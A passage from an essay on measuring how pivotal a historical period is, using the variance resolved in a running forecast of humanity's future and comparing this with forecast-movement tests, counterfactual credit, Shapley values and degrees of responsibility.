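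Ely and colleagues also describe the author of a mystery as having a "budget of variance". If the reader knows the murderer by the last page, every plot with the same initial suspicions resolves the same expected total variance, and the author can only decide when to resolve it. The total is likewise fixed for history, so one century can be more pivotal only if others are less so, and at most one century can resolve over half of the variance.

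"Suspense and Surprise" shows that a storyteller maximises suspense by resolving the same amount of variance in every period. This solution is a useful picture of a history without a hinge. Suppose there are four periods and the chance of a good outcome starts at 0.5. It moves first to 0.75 or 0.25, then to about 0.85 or 0.15, then to 0.93 or 0.07, and finally to 1 or 0. Each period resolves a variance of 1/16, a quarter of the total. Usually the forecast moves a little further in the same direction, but it can also jump to the other side of 0.5. The chance of such a reversal is about 15 per cent in the second period and 7 per cent in the fourth, when it would take the forecast from, for example, 0.93 to 0. A last-minute reversal is therefore poor evidence that the last period was special, since one can happen even when every period resolves an equal share.

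Li and colleagues tested this account of suspense on 263 people playing a card game similar to blackjack, with card sequences fixed in advance. Under one rule a player lost as soon as the total crossed a limit, while under the other only the final total counted. The same cards produced different levels of suspense under the two rules, and the differences players reported had a correlation of 0.80 with those the theory predicted. This suggests that how decisive an event feels depends on what could follow from it, which gives some support to a measure based on the whole tree. But when the researchers compared formulas player by player, average absolute change fitted best for 131 people and average squared change for only 7. The measure uses squares because they add up across periods, but squaring gives large swings more weight than most people do, so a strong sense of living through a decisive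 time is only a rough guide to the result.

### Reading pivotality from people's forecasts

Nobody has the true tree, and people's forecasts are a flawed substitute for it. If a panel of experts had regularly estimated humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years, we could square the changes in their estimates and see in which decades they changed most, but Augenblick and Rabin's theorem helps to show what would go wrong.

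They call the sum of squared changes in a person's probability "movement", and they measure uncertainty by p(1 − p), the variance of a yes-or-no outcome. The theorem is that for a person who updates rationally from correct starting probabilities, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty over any stretch of time. The proof takes one line of algebra. If a belief goes from p to q, then

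movement − uncertainty reduction = (q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q).

A rational person's next belief q equals p on average, so the right-hand side averages zero. Augenblick and Rabin extend the result to forecasts of a quantity, such as next quarter's inflation. The expected squared movement in the forecast then equals the expected fall in the variance of the quantity. With V as the quantity, this is the decomposition we proved above. They wanted a test of rationality, but the same mathematics can be used to divide up history. They acknowledge that versions of the result had appeared before, including in a footnote from 1977.

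The theorem can be used to test people's forecasts without knowing what they ought to believe. Someone whose forecasts keep moving without becoming more certain is probably changing their mind too much. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 593,218 probability estimates that 3,408 volunteers made about 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasts moved 20 per cent more than uncertainty fell. Random reporting errors could explain this only if they were implausibly large, with a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points for beliefs near 50 per cent. Some people also seem consistently more prone to excess movement than others. Among those who made an above-average number of estimates, excess movement in the first half of the year correlated at 0.71 with excess movement in the second.

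Other sources of forecasts did better. On Betfair, a betting exchange, the odds in 286,257 sporting events moved 4.6 per cent too much, and only 1.2 per cent too much after Augenblick and Rabin removed very small trades. An algorithm's estimates of each baseball team's chance of winning moved about 7 per cent too little. But sports bettors find out within hours whether they were right, and forecasters of the long-run future never will. The geopolitical volunteers are therefore probably the closer comparison, though long-run forecasters may do worse than the volunteers did.

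An excess of 20 per cent would do no harm to pivotality if it were the same in every period. Each period's resolved variance would look 20 per cent too large, and so would the total, leaving the shares unchanged. There is good reason to think it isn't the same. In an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. Quiet periods, with their steady supply of minor news, would therefore look more pivotal than they are, and dramatic periods less. Suppose a quiet decade really resolves 0.05 and a dramatic one 0.20, which makes their shares 20 and 80 per cent. If forecasts move 40 per cent too much in the first and 10 per cent too little in the second, the shares become 28 and 72 per cent. (These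 percentages are invented to show the effect.)

Random error also distorts the measure, because it accumulates with every new forecast. If each reported forecast contains an independent error with variance σ², the errors add 2σ² to the expected squared change at each step, half from each of the two forecasts being compared. A standard deviation of 5 percentage points, which seems modest for a question about human survival, adds 0.005 per step. Over a century of annual forecasts, error alone would contribute 0.5, twice the largest variance that a yes-or-no outcome can have. Over a century with only two forecasts, one at each end, it would contribute 0.005, so error alone would make the first century look a hundred times as pivotal as the second because its forecasts were more frequent.

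*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which applies Augenblick and Rabin's test to the changing beliefs of AI language models, notes that error biases measured uncertainty by the same amount at the beginning and end of a period, so the bias cancels when we subtract one from the other. Comparing p(1 − p) at the two ends of a period is therefore safer than adding up all the movements in between. But on a single path the difference can be negative, as it is after one head in the coin example. We can observe only one history, and the difference equals the resolved variance only on average over many.

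In a forecast of survival, the probability p also gives us the variance, p(1 − p). If V measures how good the future is as well, we can't calculate its variance from its expected value alone. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any path of expected values can be very likely for a perfectly rational forecaster if the possible outcomes are extreme enough. For example, an expected value that moves back and forth between 0.01 and 0.99 a hundred times would be very surprising if V could only be 0 or 1, but it could be ordinary if V might be 10 billion or minus 10 billion. To convert changes in expected value into shares of variance resolved, we would need to ask forecasters for the variance of V as well as its expected value.

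Forecasts that pass the test may still be wrong. A person who reasons perfectly from a mistaken picture of the world can show the right amount of movement, and Augenblick and Rabin say that their test can't detect this. Forecasts can also move when nothing is being settled. Ely and colleagues distinguish a game show, where the contents of a suitcase are fixed before the show begins, from a primary election, where the votes decide the result. The long-run future involves both kinds of uncertainty. If astronomers learn this year that a large comet will miss the Earth, everyone's forecast of human survival should rise. But if the comet's orbit has been fixed for thousands of years, the running forecast M(t) included the miss long ago, and this year's discovery resolves none of the variance of V.

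## Choosing the outcome scale, the probabilities and the periods

Two people who agree on every branch of the tree and its probability can still disagree about which period is the most pivotal, because they value the final outcomes differently. They may also disagree about whose probabilities to use or where one period ends and the next begins. The variance formula doesn't settle any of these questions, and the answers can change a period's pivotality from 2 per cent to 98 per cent.

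### How much better a great future is

Suppose that period A decides, at even odds, whether humanity survives. If it does, period B decides whether the future is great or merely ordinary, with a 1 per cent chance of great. Extinction is worth 0, an ordinary future 1 and a great future g. (These are invented figures.)

Once humanity has survived period A, the expected value of V is 0.99 + 0.01g. Before period A it is half that, so period A moves the running forecast by the same distance whichever way it goes. Period B takes place only half the time, and its two possible results are g − 1 apart. The variance each period resolves is therefore

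period A: ¼ × (0.99 + 0.01g)²

period B: ½ × 0.01 × 0.99 × (g − 1)².

| Value of a great future (g) | Variance resolved by A | Variance resolved by B | Pivotality of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.255 | 0.005 | 1.9% |
| 8.65 | 0.290 | 0.290 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.990 | 48.5 | 98.0% |

The outcome scale only has to specify how the gap in value between an ordinary and a great future compares with the gap between extinction and an ordinary future. Absolute values aren't needed, because adding the same amount to every value, or multiplying every value by the same positive number, leaves the shares unchanged.

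If value rises in step with the number of people who ever live, a g of 100 is far too low. MacAskill estimates that a billion people per century would add up to 10,000 trillion people over the time the Earth stays habitable, and that settling 0.1 per cent of the stars in the Milky Way would mean a trillion trillion, which is 100 million times as many. With g that high, period B resolves 99.5 per cent of the variance, the most it can. But someone who thinks that extra people add less and less value once there are a great many might accept a g of 2.

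Variance also gives unlikely, extreme outcomes more weight than expected value does. Suppose the chance of a great future falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million, while its value rises from 100 to a million. In both cases the great future adds 1 to the expected value of V for those who survive period A. But the variance that period B resolves rises from about 48.5 to about 500,000, and period A's share of the total variance drops from 2 per cent to 0.0002 per cent. This is a concern because even using expected value is controversial for such outcomes. MacAskill lists how to evaluate "tiny probabilities of enormous amounts of value" among the moral questions that still lack a good theory.

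### Futures too large for a variance

For some probability distributions, V has no finite variance. The philosopher Toby Ord described one in the comments on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* This distribution follows Richard Gott's argument about how long humanity will last, so that for every x, there is an x per cent chance that we are among the first x per cent of all the people who will ever live.

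If 100 billion people have lived so far, the final total then has a one in ten chance of exceeding a trillion and a one in a hundred chance of exceeding ten trillion. Each tenfold step is a tenth as likely as the one before but involves ten times as many people, so every step adds the same amount, about 230 billion, to the expected total. The steps never end, so the expected total is infinite. If V is proportional to population, the running forecast has no finite starting value and we can't calculate any shares.

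Ord warned that the result may be brittle. If we were certain there could be no more than 10^100 people, the expected total would be only about 20 trillion, but the variance would be around 10^111 and would depend almost entirely on the limit. Raising the limit tenfold would add about 1 per cent to the expected total and multiply the variance by ten.

A finite expected value doesn't guarantee a finite variance either. Another commenter compared Ord's distribution to the St Petersburg game, in which a player has a 1 in 2^k chance of winning 2^k for every positive whole number k. The expected winnings are infinite, but the commenter pointed out that they become finite (199) if the prizes are 1.99^k instead. The variance is still infinite unless the prizes grow by a factor of less than about 1.41 at each step. If only one period could lead to outcomes like these, we might say that it resolves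 practically all the uncertainty, but if two periods could, each one's share would be infinity divided by infinity, which is undefined.

Setting upper and lower bounds on V removes the problem, because the variance can then be at most a quarter of the squared distance between them. A gentler method is to shrink large values, for example by taking square roots. A great future worth 100 then counts as 10, and period B's pivotality falls from 98 to 57 per cent. The crudest method is to turn V into a yes-or-no question. Period A resolves all of the uncertainty if V records only whether humanity survives, while period B resolves 99.5 per cent of it if V records only whether the future is great.

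These methods always give an answer, but each depends on a moral view. Anyone who believes that the trillionth happy life adds as much as the first will reject a ceiling on value, so they can't assume that pivotality is defined.

### Gains and losses

Squaring treats good and bad news alike, so a century with a 1 per cent chance of disaster gets the same score as one with a 1 per cent chance of an equally large breakthrough. Parfit called the present period both "dangerous" and "decisive", which are separate claims. Pivotality measures only the second, and a century can be decisive because something wonderful might happen in it. This may seem wrong to people who associate the hinge of history with danger.

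Counting only falls in the forecast would give a measure of danger, but the scores for separate periods would not sum to the score for the whole. In the two-coin example, where V is 1 only if both coins land heads, the falls contribute 2/64 on the first toss and 4/64 on the second, for a total of 6/64. If we treat both tosses as a single period, the score is 3/64. It is better to express any concern about losses in V itself, for instance by widening the gap between the values of extinction and an ordinary future, because the resolved variances still sum correctly whatever values people choose.

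### Entropy and other measures of uncertainty

Someone who has no idea how much better a great future would be might prefer to measure uncertainty by entropy, which depends only on probabilities. Period A is a fair coin toss, so it resolves one bit of entropy. Period B is a 1 per cent gamble with an entropy of 0.081 bits, but it takes place only half the time, so it resolves 0.040 bits on average. Period B's share of the total uncertainty resolved is about 4 per cent, whether a great future is worth 2 or 100.

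*Quantifying Information and Uncertainty* (Frankel and Kamenica, 2019) calls a measure of uncertainty valid if, for some decision, it equals how much worse a person does on average by not knowing the truth. Variance is valid because it is the average penalty for a person who estimates a number and is penalized by the square of the error. Entropy is valid because it is the average penalty for a person who gives a probability for every outcome and is scored by the logarithm of the probability given to the one that happens.

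They also prove that a measure of how much information a piece of news contains is valid exactly when it meets three conditions: the amount is never negative, it is zero for news that changes no beliefs, and the order in which people read several pieces of news does not change the average total. Each valid measure of uncertainty has its own matching measure of information, and the expected fall in uncertainty equals the expected amount of information. So any valid measure of uncertainty would give shares that add up over history, as variance does.

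A third decision shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose someone must accept or decline an even-odds bet that humanity will survive all three centuries, in the example where the chances of surviving each are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9. The cost of uncertainty is what they expect to lose by not knowing the result before they choose.

| Century | Share of variance | Share of entropy | Share of the bettor's cost |
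|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7.6% | 8.2% | 0% |
| Second | 75.6% | 70.1% | 88.9% |
| Third | 16.8% | 21.7% | 11.1% |

Variance and entropy roughly agree here because there are only two outcomes, so it doesn't matter that entropy ignores how much outcomes differ in value. The first century resolves nothing for the bettor, who should still decline the bet whether the chance of lasting survival rises from 0.405 to 0.45 or falls to 0.

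The mathematics therefore allows measures other than variance. The case for variance is that it is based on the decision of estimating how good the future will be. In that decision, the size of every difference in V matters, and there is no arbitrary threshold like the bettor's even odds.

### Chance, credence and determinism

The probabilities in the tree could be objective chances, which hold whatever anyone believes, or credences, which are degrees of belief. Lewis (1980), in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, argues that we need both ideas. He treats chance as changing over time. In his example, a person enters a labyrinth at 11:00 and tosses a coin at each turning. The chance of reaching the centre by noon is 42 per cent at first, falls to 26 per cent after some bad luck, climbs to 78 per cent by 11:45 and becomes 100 per cent when the person arrives at 11:49. "What's past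 is no longer chancy," Lewis writes, and he compares the past to the trunk of a tree and the possible futures to its branches.

If V is 1 for reaching the centre and 0 otherwise, these chances equal the running forecast. Objective chance also suits a measure of pivotality, since we want to know what could have happened, not just what somebody expected.

Pivotality is undefined if determinism is true and the probabilities are based on an exact description of the world. Determinism is the view that the laws of nature and the exact state of the world at one moment fix everything that follows, so an exact description of the first moment would fix V. The running forecast would equal V from the start, the variance would be zero, and the pivotality of every period would be zero divided by zero. This would be so even though nobody could do the calculation. *Causal Determinism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia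 of Philosophy, explains that whether events are determined and whether anyone can predict them are separate questions.

Philosophers disagree about whether a deterministic world can contain chance. *A Subjectivist's Guide to Deterministic Chance* describes a dispute between compatibilists, who think that a determined coin toss can still have a one-half chance of landing heads, and incompatibilists, who think that the chance is 1 if it lands heads and 0 if it doesn't. Demarest (2016), in *The Universe Had One Chance*, argues that all the probabilities in such a world come from a single chance event at the beginning, and that we have good evidence for this event. McCoy (2018), in *The Universe Never Had a Chance*, replies that we have no such evidence. If Demarest is right, the first moment of the universe has a pivotality of 100 per cent and every century of human history has a pivotality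 of zero.

Historians can compare two centuries without knowing whether determinism is true if they describe the world less exactly. Lewis uses a construction by Richard Jeffrey that starts from a reasonable set of credences, divides all possible worlds into classes, and updates the credences only on which class contains the actual world. For history, the classes could specify who governs, what people have invented and how many people are alive, but not the position of every particle. Many exact states fit the same description and lead to different futures, so uncertainty remains even if determinism is true. Each description must include everything in the earlier ones, or the variances resolved in successive periods will not sum to the total resolved.

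The drawback is that a period's pivotality now depends on how detailed the description of the first moment is. If that description includes the orbits of all comets, a collision thousands of years later was settled before human history began. If it covers only events on Earth, the collision is settled when the comet arrives. Neither description is wrong, but a fair comparison must use the same level of detail for every period.

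### When a matter is fixed and when people learn it

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin on Monday and it lands under a cup. On Wednesday a friend peeks and reports the result, with an 80 per cent chance of being right. On Friday someone lifts the cup. V is 1 for heads and 0 for tails.

| Day | Event | Variance resolved, by when the result is fixed | Variance resolved, by when people learn it |
|---|---|---|---|
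| Monday | The coin lands | 0.25 | 0 |
| Wednesday | The friend reports | 0 | 0.09 |
| Friday | The cup comes off | 0 | 0.16 |

Both columns add up to 0.25 and both are correct, but they measure different things. The third column measures pivotality, for the same reason that discovering that a comet's orbit is harmless resolves no variance. The last column would help someone choose when to make a plan, because it shows when better information will arrive.

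The distinction becomes harder to apply when people are unsure about the probabilities. Lewis imagines someone who is 27 per cent confident that a coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads, 22 per cent confident that the chance is 35 per cent, and 51 per cent confident that it is 80 per cent. This person's credence in heads should be the weighted average, 62 per cent, which gives a variance of 0.236. Of this, 0.036 comes from not knowing the coin's bias and 0.199 from the toss. So about 15 per cent of the person's uncertainty is about the bias, which was settled when the coin was made.

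Much of our uncertainty about the long-run future could be of this kind. MacAskill mentions that we don't understand well how large a disaster would kill everyone. The answer depends partly on facts about biology and climate that haven't changed for a long time. If scientists work it out this century, forecasts of human survival may change a lot, which would make the century look more pivotal than it is.

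### Whose probabilities to use

MacAskill defines influentialness using "our own" probabilities, even when we consider people who know more than we do. He accounts for their extra knowledge with the usual method for valuing information. Suppose the right use of some money is worth 1 and the wrong use is worth 0. If we have a 60 per cent chance of choosing correctly and later people have an 80 per cent chance, then by our own estimate the money is worth 0.6 in our hands and 0.8 in theirs.

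Mogensen objects that judging by our own probabilities doesn't fit MacAskill's argument from history, which is that people have become more influential largely because they have learned more. An educated European in 1600 knew nothing of how vast the future might be. But by our probabilities, that ignorance doesn't reduce the expected good the person could have done, only how much they knew about it. The argument seems to require using the beliefs of people at the time instead.

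Mogensen suggests a possible solution that uses both. We would use past people's own factual and moral beliefs to work out what they would have done if they had tried to do the most good, and our beliefs to judge how much good that would have achieved. (The solution needs a further adjustment, since MacAskill's definition excludes investment.)

Pivotality is simpler in this respect because it doesn't depend on what anyone would have tried to do. But it requires the same set of probabilities for every period, because the proof that the shares add up assumes a single forecaster throughout history. Using each period's own beliefs could give badly wrong results. For example, if people in the first of the three centuries wrongly thought that all three were equally safe, with a survival chance of 0.9 each, they would calculate a pivotality of 30 per cent for their own century instead of the correct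 7.6 per cent.

The best probabilities to use are our own, with hindsight removed. We know that the Cold War ended without a nuclear war. If we used that knowledge in the forecast for 1950, the Cold War would seem to have resolved no uncertainty about whether one would happen. Lewis's account of chance suggests what to leave out. He takes the chance of an event at a given time to be the credence a reasonable person would have if they knew all of history up to that time and how chances depend on history, but nothing about how later chances turned out. To judge the 1950s, we would combine today's best understanding of how wars start with the record up to 1950. This is hard to do cleanly, because part of today's understanding comes from seeing what happened after 1950.

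### Where a period begins and ends

Because the resolved variances add up, a longer period is always at least as pivotal as any shorter period inside it. In the three-century example, the first two centuries together have a pivotality of 83 per cent. Parfit's claim about "the next few centuries" is therefore easier to satisfy than the claim MacAskill examines, which is about people alive today. MacAskill acknowledges that his version is bolder. He chose it because altruists who expected the decisive period to begin in 200 years would have a reason to save.

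Dividing the variance a period resolves by the period's length gives a rate, which is a fairer way to compare unequal periods, though length is not the only possible divisor. Suppose the next century will resolve 20 per cent of the variance, and the roughly 2,000 centuries since our species appeared resolved another 20 per cent in total. Per century, the next one would be about 2,000 times as pivotal as the average past one.

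Ord prefers to measure time in lifetimes. He estimates that about a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so the next century is more like a twentieth of human history than one part in 2,000. By this measure, the next century would be only about 20 times as pivotal as the past average. Another commenter counted the years people have lived instead of the number of people, and put the fraction between a fourteenth and a seventh, which would reduce the ratio to between 7 and 14.

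Periods could also be measured by technological progress instead of by years. MacAskill thinks the strongest argument that the present is unusually influential is that fast growth takes us through the possible inventions more quickly, which makes us more likely to reach a critical one. At the current growth rate of about 3.5 per cent a year, the world economy doubles five times in a century. At 0.1 per cent a year, five doublings would take about 3,500 years. If each doubling resolves the same amount of variance, our century resolves far more per year than a period of slower growth, but the same amount per doubling.

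The rate per year is the most natural one for the claim that a particular century is special, and the other rates can help explain why. The rate per person measures only how much uncertainty is resolved, though it is easy to mistake for leverage.

Rates are also easy to manipulate. If a coin toss takes one second, the rate during that second is very high, so anyone can make a period look extremely pivotal by drawing it tightly enough around a single event. Period boundaries can also accidentally split an event and make it look less pivotal. A war that resolves 60 per cent of the variance but runs across the turn of a century might leave 30 per cent on each side. It helps to fix the length of the periods in advance, then check whether the result changes when the boundaries move.

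A period can be defined by an event instead of calendar dates, but people must be able to tell when it has started. "The fifty years after the first nuclear weapon" works, even though the weapon appears at different dates on different branches. "The last century before extinction" doesn't, because nobody can know that it has begun. The forecast also always ends that century at the value of extinction, whereas the proof requires changes in the forecast to average zero.

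### Seen from the start or on arrival

The variance a period resolves depends on whether we measure it from the start of history or the start of the period. The three centuries resolve 0.018, 0.2025 and 0.09 when each is measured from its own start. The last two count for less when measured from the start of history, because humanity may never reach them. The third century resolves almost five times as much as the first when each is measured from its own start, but just over twice as much when both are measured from the start of history.

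The gap is much larger for a period that humanity will probably never reach. Ord calculates an extreme case. Suppose every century has the same unknown chance of some decisive event, and at first every value of that chance is equally likely. After 2,000 centuries without the event, the chance that it will happen in the next one is 1 in 2,002. But seen from the start, the chance that it would first happen in that century was only about 1 in 4 million, because the chance of getting that far without it was 1 in 2,001.

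The view from the start is the right one for comparing periods across all of history, because only those figures add up to the variance of V. In the three-century example, the figures on arrival add up to 0.31, more than the total variance of 0.24. But people who want to know how decisive their own time is have no reason to count the chance that they might never have reached it. Mogensen similarly argues that, for someone deciding whether to act now or later, comparing their influence with that of past people matters only as evidence about the influence of future people.

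People living in the second century can get shares that add up to 100 per cent by restarting the calculation from their own century. The remaining variance is 0.2475. Their own century is expected to resolve 0.2025 of it, or 82 per cent, and the third century 0.045, or 18 per cent, because they have only an even chance of reaching it. If they survive, the third century's share of the remaining variance will rise to 100 per cent. The last period always gets 100 per cent, however little variance remains, so anyone who quotes a share should also give the remaining variance.

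## Asking what would have happened had the period gone differently

People often judge how much a period mattered by asking how things would have turned out without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* quotes David Lewis's version of this idea, that a cause makes "a difference from what would have happened without it". The calculation looks simple for a single person, and Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, writes it as the value of the world minus the value of the world without that person.

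We can imagine a world without a particular inventor or donor, but not one without a particular century, because something has to happen in those hundred years. The counterfactual difference a period makes is therefore the actual outcome minus the outcome had the period gone in some other specified way, and it depends on which alternative we choose.

### Choosing a replacement

Philosophers face this problem with much smaller events. *The Non-Occurrence of Events* discusses Socrates' death by hemlock. The smallest change in which he doesn't take that exact drink is one in which he drinks slightly less, and he would still have died. That comparison absurdly implies that drinking hemlock didn't cause his death. The same problem arises for a century, because the smallest change to it produces a nearly identical century.

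There are several more useful replacements. We could compare the period with the worst course it might have taken, with the best, with a typical draw from all its possible courses, or with a continuation of the period before. Take the history in which humanity survives all three centuries of the earlier example, where the chances of surviving them are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9. V is 1. If we replace only the second century and keep the other two as they were, its counterfactual difference is

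- 1 if the replacement is extinction, the worst course
- 0.5 if the replacement is a typical draw, since half of those end in extinction
- 0 if the replacement is survival, the best course
- 0 if the replacement is a repeat of the first century, which humanity also survived.

Capoccia and Kelemen use the example of Germany in January 1933, drawing on the historian Henry Ashby Turner's study of the thirty days before Hitler became chancellor. Turner concluded that a return to full democracy was no longer possible by then, but that a military regime was. The army could control public order, many officers were hostile to Hitler, and the Nazi party was losing votes. About a dozen men made the decisions, and Turner found that they could have chosen differently.

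To see the effect of the replacement, suppose we score the Nazi regime at 0, a military regime at 60 and a full democracy at 100. (The scores are only for illustration.)

| Replacement for January 1933 | Score | Counterfactual difference |
|---|---|---|
| Full democracy, already out of reach | 100 | −100 |
| Military regime, the best course still open | 60 | −60 |
| Typical draw, if the two open courses were equally likely | 30 | −30 |
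| Nazi regime, the worst course still open | 0 | 0 |

Supposing that December's political crisis had continued only postpones the question, since the crisis would have had to end somehow. Comparing what happened with the survival of democracy attributes to January something that earlier months had already settled. That comparison would be fair for a longer period that began while democracy could still be saved.

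Social scientists have rules for excluding unfair comparisons. One is the "minimal-rewrite rule", which Capoccia and Kelemen take from earlier work on counterfactuals. It limits analysts to options that the people involved had, considered and narrowly rejected. Archives help analysts apply the rule, because they often hold as much evidence about the options people rejected as about those they chose. The rule also excludes comparisons in which the cause and the effect are so far apart that other things could not plausibly have stayed equal, such as any claim about how a decision in 1933 affects the year 10,000. The best we can do over such long periods is to compare averages over many possible continuations, as the running forecast does.

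Experts also disagree about which outcomes were possible. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, Tetlock and Lebow (2001) found that professional observers of world politics who were strongly committed to a general theory of history were more likely to deny that events it explained could easily have gone another way. Encouraging experts to imagine alternatives made many of them more open to surprise, but the more effort they put into it, the more they risked assigning too much probability to too many scenarios.

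### What is at stake in each century

We can compare two courses a period might take instead of relying on the one it actually took. A period's stake is the expected value of V if the period goes well, minus the expected value of V if it goes badly. In the three-century example, going badly means extinction, so the second term is always 0 and a century's stake is the expected value of V if that century goes well.

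Seen from the start of history, this is the chance that the other two centuries go well. It is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the second century and 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 for each of the first and third. By the time a century arrives, the earlier ones have already gone well, so only the chance that the later ones go well matters.

| Century | Stake seen from the start | Stake on arrival | Pivotality |
|---|---|---|---|
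| First | 0.45 | 0.45 | 7.6% |
| Second | 0.81 | 0.9 | 75.6% |
| Third | 0.45 | 1 | 16.8% |

The stake on arrival rises with each century because people who have survived longer have more to lose. It is highest in the third century, even though that century is much less pivotal than the second, because a stake doesn't depend on how likely the period is to go badly. If the chance of surviving the third century were 0.999999, its stake on arrival would still be 1, even though people who reached it would almost certainly survive it.

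For a period that can go only two ways, the link between the measures is exact. If p is the chance that it goes well,

variance resolved, seen on arrival = p(1 − p) × (stake on arrival)².

This is the earlier formula for resolved variance, without the chance of reaching the period. So a period is pivotal when a lot depends on how it goes and there is real doubt about how it will go. (The stake on its own matters for leverage, since preventing a disaster is worth more when the stake is high.)

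Real periods can go more than two ways, so we still have to define "well" and "badly". If "badly" means the worst possible course, every decade since 1945 has an enormous stake, because a nuclear war could have happened in any of them. If it means the average of the worse half of all courses, the stake could be much smaller. Variance doesn't require this choice because it includes every course, weighted by its probability.

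### Too much credit and too little

Counterfactual differences also don't sum to the value of the outcome. Suppose all three centuries had to go well, and did. If any one of them had ended in extinction, V would have been 0 instead of 1. Each century therefore gets a credit of 1, and the three credits sum to 3, although V is only 1.

In an example from Sempere, two donors with $1,000 each jointly fund a project that costs $2,000 and produces 15 units of good. Neither could have funded it alone, so each gets credit for all 15 units, making 30 in total. Each could instead have funded a separate $1,000 project worth 10 units. Together they would have produced 20 units, but each would have received credit for only 10. Donors who want the most personal credit would therefore choose the joint project, even though it does less good.

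Overcounting makes it hard to compare centuries. Humanity had to survive every past century to reach the present one. If we compare what happened in each past century with humanity going extinct at the time, every one of them gets full credit for everything that came later, whether humanity narrowly escaped extinction or was almost certain to survive. In this sense, the future depended on the twelfth century as much as on the twentieth.

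The opposite failure occurs when either of two periods would have been enough on its own. Suppose humanity becomes safe once it has a self-sufficient settlement on another planet, and two successive centuries each establish one. Without either settlement, the other would still have been enough, so each century has a counterfactual difference of 0, although together they made humanity safe. Sempere's example is Newton and Leibniz inventing calculus at about the same time. Dividing each credit by the number of contributors would correct the donors' total, but here it would leave each century's credit at 0.

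Philosophers call this overdetermination. Andreas and Guenther (2022) describe it with two neurons that fire together, each of which would have been enough on its own to excite a third. Both seem to be causes, but the third neuron would still have fired if only one of them had.

One kind of counterfactual difference does add up. We keep the earlier periods as they were, replace the period with a typical draw, and leave all later periods open. The difference between the expected value of V after the actual period and after a typical one is the change in the running forecast. If humanity survives all three centuries, the changes are 0.045, 0.45 and 0.1. They add up to 0.595, which is the final value of 1 minus the 0.405 expected at the start. Pivotality is therefore based on these differences, squared and averaged over all possible histories.

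This method's results depend on the order of events. Suppose each of the two centuries had an even chance of establishing a settlement, and both did. The chance of safety starts at 0.75 and reaches 1 after the first settlement, so the second gets no credit. That may be right for identifying when humanity became safe, but it seems unfair as a measure of how much each century contributed. Shapley values, Sempere's preferred fix, avoid this by averaging over different orders.

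### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern's answer to undercounting is to ask how close a factor came to being decisive.

 In *Responsibility and Blame*, the two computer scientists define a factor's degree of responsibility for an outcome as

1 / (N + 1),

where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that factor alone. If the factor isn't a cause at all, its degree of responsibility is 0.

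The main example is an election with 11 voters. If the winner gets 6 votes and the loser 5, every vote for the winner is decisive, so N is 0 and each of those six voters has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the vote is 11–0, five other people would have to switch sides before any one vote became decisive, so N is 5 and each voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6.

| Case | N | Degree of responsibility of each | Total |
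|---|---|---|---|
| Three centuries all had to go well, and did | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Either of two centuries was enough, and both went well | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 6–5 vote | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 11–0 vote | 5 | 1/6 | 1.83 |

The definition fixes undercounting, since both settlements now get some credit. It doesn't fix overcounting, because Chockler and Halpern weren't trying to divide a fixed total. They also suggest using the measure to check how well a system tolerates faults. If any one of three components would be enough, each has a degree of 1/3, and the system can lose two of them and still work. By the same reasoning, the future would be safer if no single period could ruin it.

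The definition can also handle a disaster that preempts another. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits first. Billy's would have broken the bottle anyway, so Suzy's throw doesn't count as a cause under the simple counterfactual test. Similarly, a war might destroy humanity in one century when an asteroid would have done so in the next. Under Chockler and Halpern's approach, the war is a cause with a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because the outcome would depend on the war if we removed the asteroid. The asteroid's degree of responsibility is 0.

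That result depends on which alternatives we allow. If we allow a world in which the asteroid is still on its way but somehow does no harm, the outcome depends on the war without any other change, and the war's degree rises to 1. Chockler and Halpern think it may be reasonable to exclude such cases, since in their example Billy's perfectly accurate throw would have to miss.

Another limitation is that N doesn't depend on how likely the changes were. Five wavering voters count the same as five who would never have switched. Chockler and Halpern account for probability with a separate measure, the degree of blame, which is roughly the degree of responsibility a person should have expected before acting. If ten marksmen fire and only one has a live bullet, but none of them knows which, that one has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. Each has a degree of blame of 1/10 if they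 think every rifle is equally likely to hold the live bullet.

For the three centuries, "credit" would be a better word than "blame". If the second century goes well, there is a 0.81 chance that the other two do as well, in which case the second century's degree of responsibility for survival is 1. Otherwise humanity doesn't survive and there is no credit to give. The second century's expected degree of responsibility is therefore 0.81, and for the first and third centuries it is 0.45. These values equal the stakes seen from the start.

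### Grading critical moments

Capoccia and Kelemen's score for critical junctures has two factors. The *probability jump* measures how much a juncture raised the probability of the outcome, and *temporal leverage* measures how long its effects took to play out compared with its own length. They measure the jump from the probability's lowest point so that a crisis in which the old order nearly fell can still score highly. They take the logarithm of temporal leverage because otherwise junctures in the distant past would always get the highest scores, even if they barely changed the probability.

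They rate January 1933 high on both. The month made a Nazi regime far more likely, and that regime lasted twelve years, 144 times as long as the month itself. Strictly, though, their formula uses the time until the outcome happens, not the length of the regime.

For the history in which humanity survives all three centuries, the probability-jump part of the formula gives scores of 0.025, 0.407 and 0.1. As shares of their total, these are 5, 77 and 19 per cent after rounding, close to the pivotalities of 8, 76 and 17 per cent. But if the outcome is survival to the end of the third century, including temporal leverage gives the second century, the most dangerous one, a score of 0. That century is as long as the wait that follows it, so the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. The third century has no meaningful score, because the outcome arrives as soon as it ends. Capoccia and Kelemen designed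 the formula for brief junctures with distant consequences. If the outcome were survival a million years from now, all three centuries would have nearly the same temporal leverage, and the ranking would depend on the probability jump.

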